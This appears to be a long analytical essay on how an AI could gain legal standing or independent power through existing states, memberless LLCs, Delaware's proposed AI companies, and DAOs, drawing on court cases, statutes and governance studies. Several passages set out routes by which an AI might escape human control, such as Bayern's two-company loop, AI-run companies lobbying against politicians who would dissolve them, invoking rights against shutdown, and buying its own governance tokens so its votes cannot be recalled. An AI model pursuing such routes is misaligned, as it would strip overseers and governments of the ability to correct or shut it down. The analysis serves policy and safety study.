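An AI might do better to govern an existing state than to become a new one. Suppose a superintelligence took control of every ministry in a small island country. The country would still be a state, because it would still have its people and territory, and the AI would in effect be its government. The AI could direct the country's vote at the United Nations without any legal personality of its own. Other governments might refuse to deal with it, but that would be a political choice.

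### The United Nations as a precedent

In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, killed the United Nations mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether an organisation, rather than a state, could claim compensation from a government for such a death. The Court advised in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) that an organisation could.

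The judges began from the premise that a legal system can have different kinds of subjects, depending on the needs of the community. They noted that the member states had given the organisation tasks, permanent organs and the capacity to make agreements, and that it could not carry out those tasks without legal personality. It also had to be able to protect the people it sent into danger, so the judges inferred a power to bring claims for them, although the Charter did not mention one. Israel was not yet a member, but the Court held that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create an entity whose legal personality non-members also had to recognise.

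The opening premise leaves room for an AI or a DAO, because it does not limit international personality to bodies that have territory or are made up of people. The rest of the argument depends on what states have chosen to hand over. They have handed over a good deal to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which began as a private association in Geneva. States gave it tasks under the Geneva Conventions, and many of them now grant it immunities like those of an international organisation. States could in principle do the same for an AI that monitored a ceasefire, or for a DAO that distributed money under a climate treaty. The AI or DAO would then have international personality only about as far as its job required, and the states that had created the job could redefine it.

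This reasoning would give no legal status to an AI that no state had appointed. International law would still apply through the state backing or hosting it. Two days before the *Reparation* opinion, in the Corfu Channel case, the same Court held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government attacked by a runaway AI could therefore take its complaint to the countries whose data centres were running it, if those countries knew about it.

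Ordinary company law may offer an easier way to some international rights. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and the European Court of Human Rights relied on it in 2014 when it ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Many investment treaties also let a foreign company bring a claim against a state before arbitrators. If a country let software run a company, the company might acquire such rights by being a company, without any treaty about AI. These rights can be hard to enforce against a powerful state, however, and Russia has not paid the Yukos award.

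### A company with nobody in it

From 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could control a legal person under existing law. He proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business with few compulsory rules. Its owners, called members, write most of the rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, a founder sets up an LLC, writes an agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company stays registered and keeps its property, and the program controls it without being a legal person itself.

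Many statutes, however, dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern thought that founders could draft around such rules in some states, and he also offered a second design. The founder creates two companies, makes each the sole member of the other, and then withdraws from both, so each company still has a member.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki found that other kinds of company would work just as well as an LLC, and that a company could escape a strict jurisdiction by moving its registration to a lax one. Jurisdictions compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. LoPucki expected companies run by programs to do best in crime and terrorism, because prison does not deter a program and outsiders cannot easily tell that no human is in charge.

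Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the statutes of New York and other states, concluded that they would not allow the memberless company, though he accepted that an AI could effectively control an LLC by other means. Judges might also reject the two-company loop because it relies on reading a statute in a way that its drafters plainly never intended. There are practical obstacles too. Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved. That is less of a problem for Bayern's scheme, in which a human founds the company and then leaves, but a bank would still want to know who controlled it.

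Bayern and LoPucki argue persuasively that company law was not written to keep software out. Any independence software gains this way is fairly fragile, though, since a legislature could close the gap with one sentence and a court could dissolve the company.

Recent evidence from Delaware supports LoPucki's point about competition for fees. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that corporate taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees AI-run companies could generate.

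### What the statutes require of people

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reported that several American states had changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely through computer code. Wyoming passed the best-known of these laws. According to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a DAO in Wyoming can be an LLC whose founding articles identify it as a DAO, and a second act, from 2024, covers nonprofit DAOs. The school's clinic has explored whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has a similar law. Delaware and Argentina would go further and let an AI agent openly manage a company.

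| Law or bill | Status | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, DAO companies | Passed in 2021 | A registered agent in the state to receive legal papers; smart contracts that can be updated; as passed, some activity at least once a year, or the DAO dissolves |
| Wyoming, nonprofit DAOs | Passed in 2024 | At least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose |
| Marshall Islands, DAO companies | Passed in 2022 | A local registered agent; identification of people with a large share of the votes |
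| Delaware, AI companies | Draft, not introduced by 19 November 2026 | One member, either a human or a Delaware business, who keeps the company funded and can terminate the agent |
| Argentina, "non-human corporations" | Still a bill in late September 2026 | For the DAO-like form, a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation |

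Wyoming requires a DAO's smart contracts to be updatable, so somebody must be able to change the code if a court orders the DAO to change its behaviour. A DAO whose founders had made its code permanent so that no government could interfere with it would not qualify under Wyoming's law.

Delaware's draft comes closest to legalising what Bayern described. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) defines the manager of an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, as an AI agent that acts without routine human supervision. It blocks the simplest form of Bayern's loop, because an AIC may not be the member of an AIC. That rule alone would not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that was the member of another AIC, although a state committee would have to admit every applicant. For offences that require intent, the court would not need to find a manager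 with a guilty mind, because it would presume that the agent intended everything it did and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

Companies could use the new form only during a 30-month trial, and applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the agent. An AIC would pass the third of the four tests of independence, which covers property and contracts. It would pass only the weak version of the first, because a human could always take back the decisions.

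Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form makes an AI easier to hold to account, because the company has a name, a log of its activities and money that a court can seize. They expect autonomous businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure if no such form exists. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs, so he has an interest in the outcome. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, the draft would exempt many of the records that companies give to regulators from the state's freedom of information law. That would limit what the public could see, which is in tension with the argument that the legal form makes these companies more visible.

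The member would not normally be liable for the company's debts, and this has drawn the most criticism. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents and warning of possible federal legislation. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), identifies a problem with relying on the company's own money. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with little to lose. Many may also run on the same model, so one defect would cause harm in all of them at once. Delaware's committee could reject an owner who tried to divide a business this way, but a law without such a committee would need another safeguard.

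The debate in Argentina has been more openly about power. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei compared his plan for AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answered in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that the Dutch state had delegated sovereign powers to the company, including the rights to use military force and make treaties, whereas a court could dissolve an AI company or seize its assets.

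Milei is right about the delegation, and the difference is important because ordinary company status does not include the right to raise an army. But the Dutch charter shows that a state may give a company such powers when it suits the state, and a government that found an AI-run company useful abroad might be tempted to do the same. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts called the bill an unprecedented leap into the void.

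### How courts and regulators have treated DAOs

Most DAOs have not registered anywhere, so courts have had to fit them into older legal categories. The first big case concerned Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform. A company had run the platform until 2021, when the company's two founders handed control to token holders, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for offering illegal trading.

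Since Ooki had no office, the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its forum. The judge accepted this but also told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder, so it served the founders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the CFTC won by default. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court accepted the CFTC's case that Ooki was an unincorporated association under California law, the same category as an informal club. A state could therefore sue a DAO that had never asked for legal personality. But the order affected only the website and the people around it, because the court had no means of removing the contracts from the blockchain.

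Other judges have focused on the DAO's members rather than the DAO itself. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack sued Ooki's predecessor. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that the court found that holders of governance tokens could be partners in a general partnership. Each partner is potentially liable for all of the partnership's debts, so someone with $100 of tokens might in theory owe millions.

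*Samuels v. Lido DAO* applied the idea to large investors. Lido pools its users' coins and earns rewards by helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and several venture capital firms that held them. On 18 November 2024, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), a federal court in California allowed the claim against some of the firms to proceed because Samuels had adequately alleged that they took a meaningful part in running the DAO. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* emphasises that the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025) found that only federal courts in California had dealt with DAOs' capacity to sue and be sued, and that none had yet reached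 a full decision on the merits. If the reasoning lasts, it gives a state considerable power over the people who run a DAO, at least those who are wealthy and easy to identify and find.

US sanctions on Tornado Cash tested how far a state can control code. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pools deposits from many users and lets each withdraw to a new address, which hides where the money came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying it had helped launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. Use of the mixer fell sharply, but the contracts kept running because in 2020 their developers had given up the ability to change them.

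Six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute let the Treasury block the "property" of foreign persons, and the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025. The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, which Congress could amend, and it did not protect contracts that somebody could still alter.

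Courts treated the developers more harshly than the code. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges.

An AI that wanted to use smart contracts to escape state control would face a trade-off under the Tornado Cash ruling. Contracts that nobody can change are very hard for a government to stop, but they cannot adapt to new circumstances. An AI would need contracts it could alter, and a court could more easily treat those as property or order the people behind them to act.

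### A joint status for DAOs and AIs

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* (Brown, Dahdal and colleagues, 2025) treats the registered DAO as a possible precursor to legal personality for AI. Brown and colleagues have in mind an "AI DAO", an organisation fully controlled by one AI, and acknowledge that nobody has built one. The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law presents the work as contributing to a unified approach to DAOs and AI under international law, including possible claims by future robots whose own countries deny them rights.

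*Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* discusses three ways the DAO's legal status might pass to the AI. A court could read the statutory definition of a legal person as including an AI DAO, treat the AI and the DAO as one entity, or find that the AI had become a person by exercising the DAO's rights and duties.

The second and third ways conflict with how the law treats other controllers. Courts normally treat a parent company and its subsidiary as two persons, even when the parent has full control. A guardian exercises a child's rights for years without acquiring them. The first way depends on the wording of each statute, which is becoming less favourable. Of the three US states whose DAO laws the article relies on, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah, two have now excluded AI from legal personality. International legal personality looks even further off, because under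 the reasoning in *Reparation for Injuries* countries would first have to give such an entity functions to perform.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

At least four American states had passed laws against AI personhood by late 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Tennessee followed on 28 April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

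Other attempts to deny AI legal personhood have stalled or are unfinished. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. In June the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back some of his ideas, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington were pending that month. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a proposal that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

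The main motive for the bills is liability. Maynard told Straight Arrow News, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. Some of the bills have an older target, legal rights for nature. Washington's sponsor was reacting to a city whose voters had given legal rights to a river. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of eleven things that may not be persons, including AI, the weather and astronomical objects, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

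These laws may do less than their supporters expect. They prevent an AI from being a legal person, but a Utah LLC is a legal person whoever or whatever makes its decisions. Bayern's scheme doesn't require the program to have legal status. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recognises this gap and recommends requiring natural persons to control AI systems. It describes Delaware's plan as granting corporate rights to an AI in practice, and warns that companies consisting only of machines could disempower humans.

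One worry about giving an AI rights is that it might be able to go to court to prevent people from switching it off. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would still allow the shutdown. Courts already balance fundamental rights against public safety, and a reversible suspension that preserved the system would be much easier to justify than permanent deletion. Their answer assumes that the AI obeys the court, in which case it would be no harder to restrain than a company. Its legal rights would matter little if it ignored the ruling.

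### Power without legal status

An entity can have great power with hardly any legal standing. If an AI could do enough damage, governments would bargain with it regardless of its legal status. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban on withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan. The text repeatedly calls the Taliban the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, "which is not recognized by the United States as a state". The Geneva Conventions also impose duties on armed groups in civil wars, while specifying that this does not change the groups' legal status.

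Afghanistan shows the practical value of legal status. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, most governments did not recognise them, and the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank kept in New York. The Taliban controlled the country but could not spend that money.

An AI would probably depend on such institutions more than the Taliban did, because it has no villages to feed or shelter it. It could not sue a thief who copied the key to its cryptocurrency wallet, or enforce a contract against a hosting company that took its payment and then deleted the AI. It could use a person as a front, but that person would legally own everything and might keep it.

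Registration would solve these problems, but it would also give governments an address, a bank account and assets to seize. It might also bring political influence. Since *Citizens United* in 2010, American companies have been able to spend unlimited sums on political advertising that they do not coordinate with candidates. If courts treated an AI-run company like any other, the AI could lawfully spend the company's money on campaigning against politicians who wanted to dissolve it.

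## What the record of DAOs shows

Because blockchains are public, anyone can look up which addresses voted in a DAO, how many tokens each voted with, and what happened next. Ten years of these records are better evidence of how much a DAO still depends on people than any statute is.

### How a DAO makes a decision

Suppose a member of a lending DAO wants it to pay a security firm $200,000. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, divide such decisions into stages and ask who has authority at each. The payment would go roughly as follows:

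1. The member describes the idea on a forum. Moderators and well-known members influence whether it gets any further.
2. The member submits a formal proposal with the payment written in code. Many DAOs require a minimum number of votes for this, so a small holder needs a sponsor.
3. Token holders vote, either directly or through a delegate, who votes on their behalf while they keep the tokens.
4. The program checks whether enough votes took part, which is called the quorum, and whether enough of them were in favour.
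5. The approved payment waits in a queue so that people can inspect it. In some DAOs a guardian or a security council can cancel it.
6. The smart contract sends the money. In some DAOs several people with keys must sign first.

The waiting period is useful only if somebody can act on what they find. In September 2021 members of Compound, a lending DAO, approved a faulty upgrade, and the program began giving away tokens that it should have kept. The correction had to go through the same slow procedure as the upgrade, and no vote could recover the tokens already given away, so Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked the recipients to return them and warned that they might otherwise hear from the tax authorities.

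Aave, another lending DAO, handled a security flaw faster in November 2023 because it had given a small group the power to pause its markets. The group stopped the affected markets, and members voted on the recovery afterwards. Emergency powers like this make a DAO safer, but they also let a few people stop it.

Other people can intervene from outside. Most users reach a DAO's contracts through an ordinary website, which a hosting company can take down, although a skilled user can still send instructions to the contracts directly. A lending contract also has no direct access to prices outside its blockchain, so it relies on a data feed called an oracle. Somebody has to choose that feed and replace it if it fails.

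### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The DAO, a short-lived venture fund from 2016, ran into trouble before it had financed anything. It began selling tokens on 30 April and by late May held nearly 14 per cent of all ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Investors were to vote on which start-ups to fund after volunteers called curators had checked who the applicants were, so the design gave people a role from the start.

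The flaw was in how the contract handled withdrawals. It sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. An attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as a payment arrived, before the balance had been updated. A bank clerk would make the same mistake by handing over $100, then handing over another $100 before recording the first withdrawal.

Programmers had warned about this kind of flaw in early June and had proposed fixes by 14 June. The fixes were still waiting for the members' approval on 17 June, when the attacker moved about $50 million worth of ether, 3.6 million of the fund's 11.5 million, into an account that the rules locked for 28 days.

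Some people argued that the attacker had done nothing wrong, since the code allowed the withdrawals and the code was supposed to be the contract. Meanwhile, volunteers used similar methods to move the remaining ether somewhere safer. Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the network's software that would move the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Nobody could force the change on the network, so each person who ran the software had to decide whether to install it, and exchanges had to decide which version of the record to treat as Ethereum.

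Most of them accepted the change, which took effect on 20 July. A minority kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand.

The DAO's investors were supposedly in charge, but their votes as token holders did not decide what happened to it. The people who maintained the underlying blockchain could overrule both the contract and the attacker if enough of them agreed. A DAO run by a dangerous AI would be exposed to the same kind of intervention.

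But such agreement is hard to get. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled some shared code and locked up more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity. Parity asked for a software change to release the ether, but the community was divided and it stayed locked. The DAO's investors had a stronger position because the network was still small and so much of its money was at stake. People could probably rewrite the record again in an extreme case, but a government could not count on it.

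### Who holds the votes

DAOs have become common since then, though many exist mainly on paper. Madhwal and colleagues began with all 7,864 organisations listed on the voting platform Tally and found that fewer than half had ever recorded a proposal. After removing tests, duplicates and organisations whose tokens they could not match to market data, they had 54 DAOs left, of which only 25 had completed a vote in the year before October 2026.

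Voting power in these DAOs is very concentrated. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controls about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, the ten largest control about 98 per cent, and two are enough for a majority. Average turnout in the median DAO is 4.3 per cent of all tokens. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the delegates' votes, the largest delegate could meet it alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so the DAO could not pass anything until more holders took part.

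In a made-up example of a single vote, a DAO has issued 100 million tokens, and holders have delegated 10 million of them. The shares of the largest delegate, the top five and the top ten match the medians in the study, but the other figures are invented.

| Delegate | Votes | Share of delegated votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.20 million | 42.0% |
| B | 1.80 million | 18.0% |
| C | 1.30 million | 13.0% |
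| D | 0.90 million | 9.0% |
| E | 0.67 million | 6.7% |
| The next five together | 0.91 million | 9.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.22 million | 2.2% |

Suppose a proposal needs a simple majority and a quorum of 4 million votes. If everyone in the table votes, A and B together win by 6 million to 4 million. If B stays away, A meets the quorum alone and beats all the others combined, by 4.2 million to 4 million. The bottom row may include thousands of small holders, but they can change the result only when the large delegates are almost evenly split.

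The 90 million idle tokens create a different danger. An outsider who bought slightly more than 10 million of them could outvote all the delegates combined. At $1 a token, this would cost a little over $10 million, far less than the outsider could take if the treasury held $30 million in ether. In 2022 one person gathered enough tokens to take control of Build Finance DAO and drained its funds.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which were carried out by buying votes on the open market. The paper's own research covers 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of these, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. The two studies use different selection criteria and measures, so their agreement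 is fairly good evidence that concentrated voting power is normal.

Some of the causes are rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. Three-quarters of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied require holders to register before voting, and on average only 21 per cent of eligible tokens in those DAOs are registered. Exchanges hold many of the rest for customers who own the tokens but cannot easily vote with them. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote in Uniswap, a large trading DAO, but a public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. Binance is also the largest holder of tokens in Lido, which does not require registration, and according to the paper's analysis it could guarantee the result of Lido's votes.

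Some DAOs protect themselves against bought votes by making voters lock up their tokens, for as long as four years at the trading DAO Curve. No DAO in the sample that does this has suffered an attack with bought votes. But many holders dislike having their money tied up, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary that locks them, gives the holders something they can trade and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, has 65 per cent in Balancer.

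Founders and staff are not always in control of a DAO. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of democracy in DAOs, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. Contributors such as developers and administrators could usually decide votes by themselves in only 7.54 per cent of them. The review also cites an average turnout of about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations.

An organisation can be powerful even when one person or a small group controls most of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and governments still have to take Meta seriously. But concentrated voting makes a DAO more like a company than its name suggests. If two delegates can decide everything, a government that identifies them can talk to them or arrest them.

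### DAOs with political aims

Three campaigns from 2021 and 2022 came closer to politics than the lending and trading DAOs do. Each raised money from strangers around the world within days, then needed older institutions to spend it.

ConstitutionDAO raised about $47 million from more than 17,000 people in November 2021 to buy a first printing of the US Constitution. It lost the auction to Ken Griffin, a hedge fund manager, who paid $43.2 million. The organisers had to keep back some of the money to insure, store and move the document. Rival bidders could see the size of the fund on the blockchain and estimate its maximum bid.

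To buy the document, the campaign needed, besides code, a company to act as the buyer, an exchange to turn ether into dollars, and Sotheby's to accept the bid. After losing the auction, the organisers offered refunds and closed the project, but transaction fees used up much of what some small donors had given.

AssangeDAO had the most money to spend on a political cause. In February 2022 it paid about $53 million for *Clock*, a digital artwork that counted the days Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, had spent in prison. The money went to the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity, for his legal defence. Assange went free in June 2024 after pleading guilty to one charge in a deal with American prosecutors. The Australian government had also lobbied for his release, and it is hard to tell how much the DAO's money helped.

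UkraineDAO sold a digital image of the Ukrainian flag for about $6.75 million shortly after Russia invaded in 2022. It gave the proceeds to Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity that equips soldiers. Ukraine's government published its own cryptocurrency addresses at about the same time and raised tens of millions of dollars, so a state could use the same technique and raise more.

These cases suggest that a DAO can raise political money across borders faster than most charities. But their aims were unusually simple. Everyone who paid into ConstitutionDAO agreed on one purchase, and that agreement ended with the auction. An actor in world politics has to keep deciding what to do as circumstances change, which none of the three had to do much.

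### How large the treasuries are

On paper, the biggest DAO treasuries look more like the resources of a small country. Pahari and colleagues found that Uniswap's treasury held 37 per cent of its one billion tokens in September 2025. Members voted that December to destroy 100 million of them, which would leave about 271 million in the treasury. Mantle, which runs a network built on top of Ethereum, held about 48 per cent of its 6.2 billion tokens. The table values both holdings at round prices for illustration, because market prices can halve or double within a year.

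| Organisation | Approximate amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Uniswap treasury, at $6 a token | $1.6 billion | Savings, in its own token |
| Mantle treasury's own tokens, at $1 each | $3.0 billion | Savings, in its own token |
| Médecins Sans Frontières | Nearly $2 billion | Spending every year |
| Government of Fiji | $2 billion | Spending every year |
| Gates Foundation | $9 billion | Spending every year |

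Uniswap's members can spend their $1.6 billion treasury only once, whereas Fiji's government collects taxes every year. If the members spent 5 per cent of it annually to make it last, they would have $80 million a year, roughly what the government of Tuvalu spends on a country of about 10,000 people.

It is doubtful that the DAO could raise even the $1.6 billion, because selling 271 million tokens would push the price below $6. A DAO that needed money in a crisis would probably also be selling when confidence in it, and therefore the price of its tokens, was already low. Ether or dollar-backed tokens would be more dependable, but a treasury made up mainly of a DAO's own tokens is more like a company's unissued shares than a national reserve.

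Some DAOs do have a steady income. MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, issues a currency that tracks the dollar and charges interest on loans. In 2022 its members voted to invest $500 million in government and corporate bonds. They needed an asset manager and legal trusts to do it because, as the bidders at Sotheby's had also found, the code that controlled their cryptocurrency could not own anything outside the blockchain.

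### AI voters and AI-run funds

Low turnout is the usual reason for bringing AI into DAOs. Reading proposals takes time, and most holders have too few tokens to affect the result. An AI could read and vote on every proposal.

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI would have voted on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs. Their agent read each proposal along with the forum discussion, market data and the running vote tally, and chose the option it rated best for the organisation's long-term growth. It chose the winning option in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter.

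Most of these votes were easy to predict, however, since the winning side had 99 per cent of the voting power in the median proposal. On 156 closely contested proposals, the agent matched the result only 54 per cent of the time. It still matched 91.7 per cent of all results when it could see neither the tally nor the discussion, so it was not simply copying the tally. Capponi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better. But agreeing with the majority is a poor measure of judgement, and because the votes were simulated, the test could not show what would happen if other voters reacted to the AI.

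The clearest case with real votes comes from Arbitrum, another network built on top of Ethereum. In September 2024, according to L2BEAT, a research group that votes in Arbitrum's DAO, the members lent the votes of 7 million ARB tokens for a year to Event Horizon, a project meant to give people without much money a say. Those tokens were less than a thousandth of all ARB, yet they made Event Horizon the 19th largest delegate.

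Few people used the votes. Event Horizon (2024) reported about 18 voters per proposal that December. The target was 2,625 participants, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a 2026 review. In *The mission*, Event Horizon's team explained that users cared about the decisions but did not have time for a "slow crawl through molasses". The team therefore gave each user an AI agent. The user tells the agent what matters to them, and the agent votes accordingly until the user changes the instructions.

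Votes per proposal rose to between 80 and 90, but AI agents were casting them. L2BEAT objected that the members had never approved the change. It thought the experiment worthwhile but suggested reducing the loan to 100,000 tokens, too few to swing a decision. The loan ended around September 2025, and according to the 2026 review the members did not renew it. The AI had influence for a year but no independence, because people had lent it the votes and could take them back.

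Claims about the scale of AI voting need care. The review credits Event Horizon's AI agents with more than $204 million in votes, but Event Horizon had already reported that total in October 2024, before it had any AI voters. The figure is also cumulative, so a pool worth $1 million that votes on 50 proposals would count as $50 million. In an undated profile, Event Horizon reports a total of more than $500 million across about 700 proposals and says it is governed entirely by AI voting.

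Funds that advertise an AI manager are still rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains and found ten that described AI agents as taking part in governance. One was ai16z, which presented itself as a venture fund led by an AI agent. We cannot tell from these projects' own descriptions how often a person overrules the agent. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that SingularityDAO and ElizaOS (formerly ai16z) use agents to trade automatically. An agent that trades within a portfolio defined by someone else has less freedom than one that decides the fund's purpose.

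A DAO with no human decisions seems technically possible. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a tool that turns a plain-language request into a proposal the contracts can execute, and AI can already vote on it. *QOC DAO* (2025) goes further and proposes that AI agents stand in for different groups of members, score each proposal against weighted criteria, and produce a result that the DAO accepts as final. This is still only a design, and people would have to choose the criteria and their weights at the start. Those choices would determine much of what the AI later decided.

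The main obstacle to such organisations becoming independent is that token holders have little reason to give up control for good. Holders may be more likely to lose control through inattention than to give it up willingly. In the example with delegates A to E, an AI in A's position would win every vote that B missed, and the holders who had delegated their votes to it might not check for years.

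### The best case for a DAO as an independent power

A government that wanted to eliminate a large DAO could order its website offline, prosecute its developers and tell exchanges to stop trading its token. The sanctions on Tornado Cash showed that such pressure can drive most users away while the contracts keep running. To remove the contracts, the government would need the agreement of people running the blockchain in many countries, and some of those countries' governments might be unwilling to help.

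Ordinary technical failures do not stop the contracts either. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum went down during any cloud outage in 2025. That October, a failure at Amazon's cloud service took the exchange Coinbase offline within minutes. The blockchains kept working, though many customers could not reach them.

A DAO can also hold money that no bank can block. The United States could not have frozen ether as it froze the Afghan central bank's dollars. But ether's price is volatile, and a DAO that wants a stable currency has less of this protection. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at a particular address, and Circle, one of the largest, did so to Tornado Cash in 2022.

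A DAO does quite well at paying for its own running. Users pay a fee each time they use a smart contract, so the contract needs no server of its own and can keep working after its makers go bankrupt. An AI that ran the DAO would cost far more, because it would need powerful computers all the time. It might rent them from networks that pool many owners' machines, and Wu reports that more than 70 independent operators trained a fairly large language model together in early 2026. But these networks are weaker than they look. One of them, io.net, lists 327,000 devices, of which between 2,000 and 7,000 are active on a typical day. Another, Chutes, pays its computer suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers.

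An unregistered DAO is in a weaker position on property and contracts. Several AI and blockchain projects merged in 2024 in a deal worth $7.5 billion. When Ocean Protocol left the alliance the next year over about $84 million in disputed tokens, there was no established legal procedure for resolving the dispute. States keep agreements without a court above them, but they have diplomats, remember past dealings and can retaliate.

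States have had to respond to DAOs, mostly through regulators and prosecutors. They do not yet have to reckon with any DAO as they do with SpaceX, though they might if one ran a payment system that a country's trade depended on. No DAO has yet forced a government to change its foreign policy, and the political campaigns of 2021 and 2022 did not come close.

The best case currently fails the test of deciding without human approval. A DAO's code makes it hard to shut down, but its choices come from token holders, delegates and people with emergency keys. Unchangeable contracts like Tornado Cash's run without these people but cannot adapt. An AI could make the choices instead, as Event Horizon's agents did on a small scale with borrowed votes. An AI that bought its own tokens with money it had earned would be harder to control, because no one could recall its votes.

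## What tests and incidents show about AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents can earn money of their own by giving them small businesses to run without supervision.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, created a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The business is simple, but a series of small mistakes can ruin it. The Decoder reported that in the first version, from 2025, every model failed in some runs. An agent would treat an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, then repeat itself or abandon the job. Models that could take in more text at once had the same problem.

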